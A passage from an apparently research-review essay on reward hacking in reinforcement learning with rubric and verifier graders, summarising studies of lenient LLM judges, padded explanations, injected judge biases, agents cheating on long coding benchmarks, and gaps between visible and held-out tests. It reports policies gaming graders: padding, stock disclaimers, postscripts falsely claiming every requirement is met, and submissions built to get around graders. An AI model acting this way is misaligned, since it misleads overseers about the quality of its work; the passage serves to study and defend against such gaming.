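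One criterion from the study's rubrics asks an answer to state that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. Each of the following invented answers fails it in a different way:

- The answer says that plasma grows faster than the red cells, and stops there. The judge accepts half of a two-part requirement. Partial fulfilment of this sort made up 36.0% of the cases.
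- The answer says that blood counts often look low in pregnancy. The judge supplies the missing explanation and credits the answer with it. Inferring what the answer never stated accounted for 34.6%.
- The answer discusses iron deficiency in pregnancy, which is another cause of low blood counts. The judge matches the topic and overlooks the claim. Such loose matching accounted for 29.4%.

To prevent the first of these errors, the grading prompt instructed every judge to fail a criterion if any required part was missing, except for items that a rubric offers only as examples. The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy produced more answers of the kind that judges already tended to overrate, and doesn't seem to have discovered exotic tricks.

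In all three cases, the judge fills in what the answer leaves out, as a sympathetic reader might. This is easier to do when the answer is fluent and on topic. Such lenient grading is one source of work that looks finished but is wrong, and a more careful judge removes much of that work.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A careful judge can still reward a bad answer if the rubric doesn't mention what is bad about it. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against those of the original policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

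The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The last column of the table gives the change when the same policy answered HealthBench questions, which it hadn't trained on.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
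| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness clearly improved. Overall quality fell less with a stronger judge. In medicine, it fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, the strong judge cut the fall from about 1.7 points to 0.3. Even in science with the strong judge, judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy on only 37.6% of questions.

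The wording of the judge's instructions probably affected the 78.4% result. When judging without a rubric, the judge had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A judge with different instructions might have tolerated more padding. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because the researchers also counted the false claims and the number rose.

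They trace the problem to what rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria from 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a named fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench were more balanced but leaned the same way, at 76.1% and 22.5% respectively. It is easy to list ten facts that a good answer should contain, but impossible to list every way an answer might be misleading or beside the point.

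Under such a rubric, adding a sentence usually raises the expected score, because it may match another criterion and probably won't lose points if it is false or irrelevant. Even a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" is a weak deterrent, because once an answer contains one error, further errors don't lower the score.

Training lengthened the policy's answers from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The policy met 42.5% of the criteria that reward including something, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the other criteria than before. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where it rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Disclaimers are among the easiest sentences to add to a medical answer, since the same one fits almost any question.

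For a given question, answers that met more of the presence criteria contained more claims in total and more false ones, but the proportion that were false hardly changed. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has one error on average and an answer with 60 has three. The longer answer is also more complete, and the rubric mostly counts completeness.

All of this evidence is correlational. The researchers did not train a second policy on a rubric with more weight on errors, so they can't say how much of the decline the imbalance caused. They also trained each configuration only once.

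### A task with an exact true reward

The rubric experiments relied on a panel of models to measure quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a task whose true reward a program can calculate.

The policy receives a set of access rules, an AI agent's request to use a tool, and the decision to allow or block it. It writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the login level and the type of data involved. These combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can try every combination and find the smallest sets of features that settle the decision regardless of the other features' values.

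The true reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that mattered. Recall, R, is the share of a smallest deciding set that the explanation cites, using whichever set fits best. An explanation therefore loses reward for leaving out a cause or citing something irrelevant.

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against a grader that checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. This check is common in research on explanations. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so an explanation that cites every feature always passes.

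The policy learned to pad its outputs. After 150 training steps, its grade on 96 held-out cases was 0.940, while its true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, the true reward ended at 0.639. Two runs that trained on the true reward instead reached 0.838 and 0.905, so the policy was capable of doing better.

In one explanation from the last training step, the policy attributes a blocked request to eight features: the user being an intern, the missing login, the access scope, the use of e-mail, the personal data, the credentials, the public web address and two earlier violations. Only three of them decided the case. Precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and the true reward is 0.55, but the grader awarded 1.00. The explanation reads like a careful auditor's note, but anyone using it to fix the access rules would mostly look in the wrong places.

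In that run, the padded explanations cited more features than before (7.5, up from 6.0) in fewer words (57, down from 65). A developer watching for growing length, as one might after reading Mahmoud and colleagues, would have missed the padding. Extra length is only one of the forms padding takes when the grader can't detect it.

### Optimistic errors and random noise

The same study trained the policy against other flawed graders. It calls a grader optimistic if it scores outputs above their true reward on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. The study also measured how often each grader prefers the worse of two explanations. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs. All runs started at 0.731.

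| Grader used in training | Type of error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | None | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks whether the cited features suffice | Optimistic | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Measures recall and ignores precision | Optimistic | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | Optimistic | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | Random noise | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | Random noise | 0.678 and 0.648 |
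| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | Random noise | 0.641 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | Ranking mostly correct | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Confuses related features | Ranking mostly correct | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Language model reads which features the text cites | Ranking mostly correct | 0.865 |

Heavy noise lowered the final true reward about as much as the grader that rewarded padding did. But the noisy graders' own scores fell even faster than the true reward, so a developer would have seen that training was going badly. With the grader that rewarded padding, the developer would have seen a score of 0.940 despite the harm.

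Noise also has to be severe to do this much harm. With a 15% error rate per feature, a grader misreads at least one of the ten features in about 80% of explanations. Random mistakes affect good and bad explanations alike, so over many attempts they mostly weaken the signal. An optimistic grader makes the same mistake every time, which pushes the policy in one direction.

Arunkumar and colleagues put a number on the difference. If s is the probability that the grader prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the share of training steps in which the attempts received different grades and the policy could learn something, then the loss of true reward is roughly

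loss ≈ β × s × u,

where β is 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The grader that misreads 30% of the features prefers the worse explanation 35% of the time, against 21% for the one that checks sufficiency. They still did similar damage, because each ranking error by an optimistic grader cost about 2.3 times as much. The true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.7 and 7.3.

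The grader that checked only the decision failed in another way. Nearly every attempt stated the right decision and got full marks, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The policy's grade stayed at 1.00 while the quality of its explanations declined slightly.

Graders that misjudged the overall level of quality but mostly ranked the explanations correctly did little or no harm. A grader with a missing access rule scored the explanations far too low, but the policy still ended about as well as with the exact reward. This makes sense for training methods that compare several attempts at the same task, because subtracting the same amount from every grade doesn't affect the comparison.

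The run graded by a language model is evidence against distrusting all such judges, but it is only one run, and the model's task was easy. It only had to report which features a short text cited, and a formula computed the grade from that. The medical judges had to decide whether an answer met a criterion written in ordinary language, which leaves far more room for lenient grading.

### What did not replicate

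The researchers repeated the experiment with different training software, a second model family and several technical settings. Training with the padding-blind grader again reduced true reward in all ten runs, and by a statistically clear margin in seven. The loss relative to training on the exact reward was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original runs. Five preregistered attempts to explain this difference all failed. Optimistic graders again did more damage per ranking error than pessimistic ones, but this time the ratio could have been as low as 1, meaning equal damage. The values of β were also much smaller than before, so the formula is not a reliable way to predict how much harm a given grader will do.

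A policy may need some skill before it can exploit a grader at all. In one of these runs, Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another developer, lost almost nothing at first (0.02), but it lost 0.09 after longer preparatory training made it better at the task. The other attempts to find a steady increase in exploitation with skill failed, so this looks more like a threshold than a trend.

The padding policy also explained decisions under five real access policies of the kind companies use for cloud software. It again cited nearly everything, yet it got the highest combined score of all the models compared, though the margins were within chance. On these policies, citing too much lowers the true reward only slightly, so even an exactly computed measure can be lenient towards padding. The only hint of the problem was the separate figure for precision.

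### Judges with known tastes

Padding exploits what a grader leaves out. Judges can also have positive tastes that have nothing to do with the task, such as a liking for a confident tone. In ordinary training many such biases are mixed together, and nobody knows when the policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to a judge one at a time. Their reward is

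biased grade = clean grade + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the answer has the favoured feature and 0 otherwise. The clean grade comes from an ordinary judge using the rubric. The researchers recorded both grades throughout, so they could see when the two parted.

They tested four grader biases, which favoured certain words, phrases that wish the reader well, self-praise, and a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with each bias on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering medical questions. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to exploit the bias while the clean grade stalled or fell. When the grader favoured certain words on the instruction task, the model filled its answers with the word "empower". With the self-praise bias, it ended its answers with a postscript declaring that they met every requirement.

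The time the policy took to find a bias varied greatly. On medical questions it adopted the kind phrases by about step 68 and self-praise only by about step 460. The researchers suggest that the policy finds a bias sooner if the favoured feature already goes with good answers. Early in training, good answers were about as likely as bad ones to contain the kind phrases but much less likely to contain self-praise, so ordinary learning at first worked against self-praise. Moya and colleagues' analysis suggests something similar, since there too a shortcut grows faster when it resembles good work. With only six cases, though, it is hard to separate this effect from how common each habit was at the start. The researchers think rarity explains why the policy never found the bias in two of the combinations.

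Once the policy had found a bias in the grader, it usually learned to exploit it quickly. The exception was the bias towards a fixed layout, which the model could produce only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. So here too, it matters how easily the model can produce the favoured feature.

The effect on other tests varied. On a separate test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7. Training with a clean judge raised this to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 23.7. On medical questions, the original model scored 42.8. Clean training raised this to 47.4, while training with favoured words raised it only to 44.4. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model picks the better of two answers, several of the affected models showed no loss. The researchers suspect that the judge in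 that test has some of the same biases. If so, held-out tests offer less protection when another language model marks them.

The changes were also hard to spot in single answers. For example, a postscript about meeting every requirement looks harmless until one sees that nearly every answer now includes one. A language model that inspected samples from individual training steps missed the problem in three of the six runs. A detection agent that could compare early answers with late ones and run its own statistics found the problem in all six, usually close to the right step.

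These runs show that a small policy will find a bias like this one without anyone pointing it out, if the rewarded feature turns up often enough by chance. But a bonus of 0.5 for a single feature is a large and perfectly reliable reward, so we can't infer from these runs how often ordinary judges have biases worth exploiting.

### From short answers to long work

All three studies used small policies, with about 4 to 32 billion parameters, and short answers, limited to 2,000 tokens in the main rubric study and 220 in the access-control study. No policy worked through a task with tools, so any conclusion about weeks of work is an inference from these experiments. Rubrics are nonetheless spreading to agents, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists several agent systems that use them.

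The imbalance in rubrics seems likely to carry over, because it comes from the difficulty of writing rubrics rather than the size of the policy. A rubric for the database engine can easily require crash recovery, documentation and a benchmark report, but it can't list every way 60,000 lines of code might lose a record. Training on that rubric would reward an agent more for adding a recovery module and describing it well than for making sure it works.

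Judges' tendency to give credit for a requirement that is only partly met could also matter more. "Every write reaches the disk before the engine confirms it" is one criterion, but it applies to every piece of code that saves a record. A judge that sees one file follow the rule and assumes the others do too would be making the same mistake as the medical judges, but with many more places where the rule could be broken.

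The 65% exploitation rate that a 7-billion-parameter model reached in medicine is not a reason to expect the same rate on programming tasks. Frontier models are much more capable, so they may meet more criteria honestly, but they may also be better at finding what the judge overlooks. The results for Phi-3.5-mini hint at the second possibility, but they cover a very narrow range of ability.

The errors that agents can exploit also depend on the type of work. A grader can test a database engine by running it, cutting the power and counting the surviving records, which exposes an empty recovery module however well the agent describes it. A long research report is closer to the medical answers, because much of its quality depends on claims that a judge can recognize more easily than verify. I expect a greater danger there of padding and of unsupported claims that make the report look complete.

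Developers can look for optimistic errors before training begins. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each grader texts with known faults, including padded ones, and checked which it preferred. This took little work because the texts were explanations of a few sentences, which a template could generate. For the database engine, developers would have to plant faults in complete, working engines and check which faults the judge missed.

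## Why longer outputs leave more room for accepted errors

The experiments so far graded answers of at most a few thousand tokens. Critics expect the same problems to get worse as the work gets longer. Short calculations can illustrate how large the effects could be, but they depend on assumptions that real projects may not meet.

### Hidden defects add up

Suppose each part of a program has a 1% chance of containing a defect that the grader misses. If these defects occur independently, a program with n parts has at least one with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That probability is 9.6% for 10 parts and 95% for 300, even though the grader checks every part equally well.

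| Chance of a hidden defect per part | 10 parts | 100 parts | 300 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

For a 300-part program to be as safe as a 10-part one, the chance per part has to fall from 1% to about 0.03%.

The result depends heavily on whether the parts fail independently. If the 300 parts form 30 groups that share code, and each group has a 1% chance of failing together, the program has a hidden defect only 26% of the time, though it then has at least ten. The calculation also counts a program as wrong if it has a single defect, and people use commercial software even though nearly all of it fails that standard. A 300-part program would have three hidden defects on average, and a defect that misaligns a column matters much less than one that loses a customer's records.

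Defects can also arise between parts that work well alone. A database engine might make backups and delete records correctly, but produce a damaged backup if someone deletes records while the backup is running. An engine with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so 10 features make 45 pairs and 100 features make 4,950. If a developer writes 20 tests per feature, the number of tests grows from 200 to 2,000, but the number of tests per pair falls from about 4.4 to 0.4.

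However, most pairs of features never affect each other. If each feature interacts with only five others, 100 features have 250 interacting pairs, and that number grows in proportion to the number of features. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that reward hacking grew with code size but that some large programs with separate modules were easier to break up.

### When correct work is rare

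A false-accept rate of 5% sounds low, but its effect depends on how often the policy succeeds. Let c be the share of attempts that are correct and f the false-accept rate. If the grader passes every correct output, the correct share of accepted outputs is

c / (c + f(1 − c)).

With a false-accept rate f of 5%, 95% of accepted outputs are correct if half of the attempts succeed. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 17% of accepted outputs are correct, because out of 1,000 attempts the grader passes the 10 correct ones and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones. So if longer tasks are harder and f stays the same, training on longer tasks starts with a high hacked share.

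The same arithmetic affects which tasks developers choose. If they require at least one success in 64 attempts, as some of Barber and Denain's interviewees did, a task that the policy can't do at all will still qualify about 96% of the time and look hard but learnable.

Training can still recover from such a start if the grader's mistakes are random. In the model by Rad and colleagues, correct designs then eventually take over, even if only 1% of attempts are correct at first. But if the 5% consists of one design that always passes, such as the memory-only engine, that design starts out about five times as common as correct work and earns the same reward. In the simplest case Moya and colleagues analysed, it would take over.

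### How far training moves a long output

The KL divergence of a whole output is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. If training adds 0.001 nats of divergence at each token, a 500-token answer diverges by 0.5 nats.

For a long run the total would be much larger. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 software jobs that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The average run processed 27.2 million tokens, of which the agents wrote about 140,000 (0.5%). The rest was mostly instructions and tool output that the agents reread at every step. At 0.001 nats per written token, training would move such a run by about 140 nats. Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n setting, which picks the best of 60,000 short answers, moves a policy by about 10 nats.

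Nobody knows what 140 nats would do to quality. Gao and colleagues' KL divergence curves come from single responses to text prompts and have not been tested on long agent runs. Quality might peak at the same total distance, at the same distance per token, or somewhere else. Gao and colleagues also advise against comparing different optimization methods by KL divergence, because a policy can move a long way without its reward changing. For example, an agent that only learned to word its code comments differently would increase its total KL divergence with every comment.

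Training also changes the probabilities of some tokens much more than others. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems. The probabilities hardly changed at more than 83% of token positions under one training method, and at more than 98% under a more restrictive one. On average, the changes were largest near the start of an answer, but individual answers had large changes throughout. Replacing a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices was enough to recover the gain in accuracy.

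If the tokens that matter are mostly early choices of approach, a long run may not contain many more of them than a short one. But the total still grows with length if every new file brings new choices. Coding agents provide a little evidence. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how uncertain a policy was about its next token. The average fell from 0.399 nats in the first 40 turns to 0.312 in the next 40, so the later choices were more constrained but still far from fixed.

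### Faults that show themselves

Long tasks also expose defects that would stay hidden in short ones. If an agent writes a faulty sorting routine in the first week, the reports it builds in the second week will come out in the wrong order. The agent can then fix the routine, and if it doesn't, several tests will probably fail at once.

Desai and colleagues had a language model review 526 failed runs in which the agent was to blame. It found signs of inadequate testing in 524 of them, which suggests that better tests by the agent could have exposed the fault before submission. The final grader caught all of these faults, though, so they may be easier to find than the ones it missed.

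A fault shows up only if later work depends on the faulty code and the agent runs the program under conditions that expose the fault. The memory-only engine supports every later feature as long as the power stays on. Even an agent that sees a symptom may not look for the cause. Yao and colleagues observed that coding agents often recover from small mistakes, for instance by opening a more relevant file, but rarely give up a wrong first idea about a bug's cause. Such an agent might correct each report and leave the sorting routine unchanged.

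Defects that the tests catch can also be evidence of defects that they miss. Suppose half of all attempts are careful and contain on average 0.5 defects that the tests catch and 0.1 that they miss. The other half are careless and contain on average 5 that the tests catch and 3 that they miss. If defects occur at random at these rates, about 52% of all attempts contain a defect that the tests miss. Careless attempts almost never pass, so only about 10% of passing attempts contain one.

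Training can make a perfect test result an unreliable sign of careful work. The grade improves when a policy fixes defects that the tests catch, so the policy might learn to fix those and remain careless about the rest. How much this happens probably depends on whether general care or attention to the tests is easier to learn.

### Many checks are hard to fool together

If ten independent checks each catch a shortcut half of the time, all ten will miss it only about once in 1,000 attempts. Long projects allow many such checks. SWE-Marathon's graders combine tests, comparisons with existing software, speed limits and scans for forbidden shortcuts. For some applications, another agent also tries out the product in a browser. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers, and an agent that fails any of the roughly 3,600 tests gets no credit.

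Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, 1,300 runs in total. No combination solved more than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of runs the agent took at least one step towards cheating, and in 132 runs (10.2%) the submitted work contained a way around the grader. None of those 132 submissions received credit.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a similar benefit from combining protections on much shorter tasks. Together, restricting file access, enforcing strict output formats, verifying each step and randomizing intermediate results cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%. No single measure reduced exploits as much, and the success rate hardly changed.

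SWE-Marathon's result covers only the cheating that its audit detected from traces in each run's record and alarms built into the graders. A shortcut that left no trace and set off no alarm would count as an honest success, and Desai and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. They also evaluated agents without training them on these tasks. A policy trained against the same checks for thousands of episodes would have many more chances to find a gap in them.

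Checks are only independent if they fail for different reasons. None of the 2,000 tests of the database engine cuts the power, so they all miss errors that only a power cut would reveal, and another 2,000 tests of the same kind would miss them too. The SWE-Marathon task of building a chat service like Slack includes a better test, in which the grader abruptly stops one of the three servers and requires the other two to keep working.

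### Gentler selection and fewer episodes

The limit on how far best-of-n can move a policy does not depend on output length. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the limit is log n − (n − 1)/n nats. Picking the best of 64 attempts therefore moves the policy by at most 3.2 nats, whether each attempt is 60 lines long or 60,000.

Best-of-n selection can make any kind of output at most n times as common. If one attempt in 1,000 contains a particular trick, the best of 64 will contain it at most 6.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because it can reinforce the trick repeatedly. But the best-of-n limit gives little protection against defects that are common from the start. If 95% of programs have a defect the grader can't detect, about 95% of the selected programs will have one too.

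Long episodes are expensive, so a developer with a fixed budget can run and grade fewer attempts at long tasks than at short ones. A single SWE-Marathon run can cost hundreds of dollars, and the full set costs tens of thousands, though no run lasts more than ten hours. It is hard to say how much safety the smaller number of attempts provides. In the copied-hint experiment by Moya and colleagues, 320 graded answers were enough to eliminate most of the correct ones, but that model had already learned the shortcut before training began.

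### Habits from short tasks

A developer who can run only a few long episodes will probably train the same policy on many short ones, and the habits it learns there may carry over to long tasks. Some agents trained on short puzzles and web tasks also did better on longer ones, so useful habits can carry over.

Thaman's results suggest that a tendency to cheat can carry over as well. He tested 13 models, most from 2024 and 2025, on tasks such as processing data and searching logs. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the set-up in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base model, but mainly through reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The two models differ in everything that followed their initial training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

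Thaman also linked up to seven steps into chains. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth step is also the first that the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data, so the jump may be due more to the loss of self-checking than to length. Thaman ran only five chains of each length per model, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

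In another test, he made the honest solution harder while leaving the same shortcuts available. The median number of tool calls in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23. The exploit rate rose for every model, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This makes sense if honest work takes more effort in a longer task but a shortcut takes about the same. But the harder versions also had tighter time limits and more hidden checks, so length was not the only difference.

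All of these runs ended within 15 minutes, and an exploit is not always an accepted error. An agent that copies the right answer from a leftover file has cheated, but its output is correct. The runs therefore only weakly support the inference that tasks lasting weeks would produce more accepted errors for this reason.

### When splitting the work makes it checkable

Developers can reduce several of these problems by splitting a long job into parts that are short enough to check. This works best if each part has a written specification of what it accepts and returns, and the other parts use it only as specified. Developers can then change one part without breaking the others, provided it still meets its specification. Each new part needs only its own tests and tests of its connections. An engine with 100 features and five connections per feature needs checks for 100 parts and 250 connections,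 rather than for all 4,950 pairs of features.

Hidden defects still add up as the number of parts grows, but extra checks can offset this. A second independent check that catches 90% of what the first one misses reduces the chance of a hidden defect from 1% to 0.1% per part, and a third reduces it to 0.01%. For a 300-part program, the chance of at least one hidden defect falls from 95% to 26% and then to 3%. With three checks per part, the total number of checks still grows linearly with the number of parts. Short parts are also easier to check because a person or a model can read them in full.

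Splitting the work into separately tested parts misses errors that exist only in the whole. Suppose one part of the database engine is specified to accept and confirm each record, and another to copy all records to disk at shutdown. Both parts can pass all their tests while the engine loses confirmed records in a power failure, because neither specification covers the time between confirmation and shutdown. Somebody has to know that durability is a property of the whole engine and test the whole engine for it.

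Desai and colleagues give an example from the chat service. One agent's version passed the checks of its server and message protocols, but the grading agent opened it in a browser and found that new users couldn't get past the registration window to reach the messages.

Research reports have similar problems. Every section can be accurate even though two of them count the same evidence twice, or the conclusion relies on a definition that changed halfway through. Specifications are also harder to write for the parts of an argument than for the parts of a program, so splitting the work probably helps less with reports. If the agent itself divides the work and writes the specifications, training may favour specifications that are easy to meet.

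### Grading each step

Another way to divide the work is to grade each step that leads to the result, using a learned grader called a process reward model. This is attractive for hard tasks, where the policy often has nothing else to learn from. In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every sampled attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one set of maths questions, and on 82.9% in a harder set.

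The simplest method multiplies the step scores and trains on the product. Agrawal and colleagues found that on hard problems the step score rose quickly, while the share of correct answers barely changed. When trained this way on ordinary problems, the small model solved 31% of a set of school maths questions, compared with 71% when trained on final answers alone. A model with 7 billion parameters lost about a point or less on most tests.

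Wrong answers with high step scores tended to have more words and more steps than wrong answers with low ones. No step score is above 1, so an extra step can't raise the product of the step scores. The grader therefore seems to have scored the individual steps of long, orderly answers too generously.

VeriGate, the method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, lets the final answer overrule the step scores. The policy makes eight attempts at each problem. If some pass and some fail, training uses only the final result, and it turns to the step scores only if all eight fail. Each step then gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the same attempt:

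cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S,

where rⱼ is the score of step j and S is the last step. Training compares these sums across the eight attempts, so a habit that adds the same amount to every sum gains nothing.

The small model then solved 72% of the school questions. It also solved 27.7% of a set of competition problems, compared with 15.1% after training on final answers alone. Without the rule that gives the final answer priority, it solved only 7.2% of the competition problems. With the same rule added to the multiplied scores, it solved 71% of the school questions and 25.3% of the competition problems, so most of the benefit came from restricting when the step scores count.

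The step grader was still useful even though it could be exploited. When the researchers trained the small model only on problems from one set that it had always failed, training with the multiplied step scores raised its result on the school questions to 64.5%. Training with final answers, which gave almost no signal on those problems, led to a result of 49.4%.

VeriGate depends on a nearly exact final check, which is possible for maths answers but may not be for a long agent task. If the check accepted 5% of wrong attempts, at least one in a group of eight wrong attempts would pass about 34% of the time. VeriGate would then ignore the step scores and reinforce the wrong attempt. Longer runs might also make the summed step scores easier to exploit, since an attempt with many trivial but well-scored steps gets more credit than a short one. Agrawal and colleagues tested only maths answers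 of up to 2,048 tokens, so neither problem had much chance to appear.

### Grading a run before it ends

Yao and colleagues shorten the work that needs grading by predicting the final result from the first part of a run. For each task, a strong model compares earlier attempts that passed the final tests with ones that failed, then writes a rubric of early signs of success, such as reproducing the bug or recovering from an unproductive approach. During training, the policy stops after 40 steps and a judge grades the unfinished run against the rubric, so the final tests aren't needed.

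The researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The model solved 44.5% of held-out issues before training. Training on complete runs and final tests raised this to 49.7%, and training on early grades raised it to 51.6% with 52.7% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy between the two methods is small, and the published margins of error don't include variation between training runs, so the safer conclusion is that early grading did about as well with about half the tokens. That token count excludes the earlier runs used to create the rubrics.

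Early grades distinguish between attempts that end with the same result. Training on complete runs meant discarding 34.3% of groups because every attempt in the group got the same grade. With early grades, the judge found too little difference in only 9.9% of groups.

Yet the early grade and the final tests agreed on which of two attempts was better in only 60.9% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The policy may have improved anyway because many of the disagreements were random, and mild random noise did little harm in the experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues. Success on the validation tasks was still rising slightly after 512 training steps, with no sign of over-optimization.

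The rubrics can also repeat the faults of the final tests. If a shortcut passed those tests in the earlier runs, the model that writes the rubric is given it as an example of success. Only 0.3% of the 1,891 rubrics the researchers analysed concerned non-functional risks, such as security and reliability problems. A model-written rubric for the database engine would probably not mention power failures.

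Early grading works on bug fixes partly because agents seldom abandon their first idea, so a grader can predict much of what will follow from the first 40 steps. In a three-week project, the first 40 steps might contain little more than a plan. Developers would need separate rubrics for many later stages, and to write them they would need finished projects whose quality somebody had already judged correctly.

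## Measured gaps between passing tests and working software

*SpecBench*, by four researchers at Weco AI, measures whether tests miss more faults in longer programs. It tests each program twice, once with tests that the agent worked against and once with tests it never saw.

### Two test suites for each program

Each task gives the agent a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and a visible test suite that the agent runs repeatedly as it improves its program. Each visible test covers a single feature. For a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard query language, one test might select some rows, another might join two tables, and another might group rows by a column. The held-out tests combine these features, for example in one query that joins two tables, groups the result and filters the groups. The gap is

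Δ = s_visible − s_held-out,

where each s is the share of tests that the program passes. If a program passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out tests, the gap is 38 points.

SpecBench counts any positive gap as reward hacking because the specification already tells the agent that users will combine the features, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. Every task comes with a reference program that passes both suites. A program that fails every test also has a gap of zero, so a zero gap doesn't mean that a program works.

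The 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating system kernel. The reference programs for these two have about 1,500 and 110,000 lines, respectively. The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.2-Codex), Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6), and the open-source agent OpenCode with several models from Chinese developers.

In each run, an outer program called the agent again and again and decided which version of the code it should work on next. The researchers compared three ways of deciding:

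- Linear always continues from the latest version and submits the last one.
- Autoresearch also works on one version after another, but keeps the one with the highest visible score.
- AIDE can return to an earlier version and branch off from it, and picks versions by their visible score.

A search with AIDE typically took two to four hours. The whole study comprised about 2,000 runs and cost about $39,000.

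### What the held-out tests revealed

Almost every combination of model and search strategy had a near-perfect visible score, but the held-out scores varied widely, so a developer who saw only the visible results could hardly have told a strong model from a weak one.

The gap grew with the size of the reference program. The researchers emphasize the 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds. It rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (28 according to the abstract), or about 50 points between the parser and the kernel. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The average gap also grew, but code size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21).

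Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. The researchers measured strength by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is a crude guide to programming skill. Claude Code, which ran a frontier model of the time, still had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies.

No strategy was reliably the safest. AIDE gave Codex its best held-out score but OpenCode its largest gap. The typical gap never disappeared with more search, and in several settings both the typical and the worst gaps widened.

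The gap between visible and held-out scores can widen even as a program improves. For example, if an agent raises its visible score from 60% to 100% and its held-out score from 20% to 35%, the gap grows from 40 to 65 points. The growing gaps are therefore good evidence that visible scores become less informative during a search, but weaker evidence that the programs get worse.

### Longer searches for faster code

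An earlier study by the same team, which SpecBench includes as an appendix, looked at agents that try to make existing code faster or better. In 43 of its tasks, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The agent saw only how fast the kernel ran by itself. The researchers then used the kernel to train a complete model and measured the training speed. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster alone but training did not speed up, or if the training test failed altogether.

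They also used ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of hard scheduling, packing and similar problems. Here the agent saw its score on a few instances of each problem, and the researchers computed the real score on the full hidden set. Three frontier models worked on each task for 100 steps. Across all versions of the experiment, 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results improved the visible score without improving the real one.

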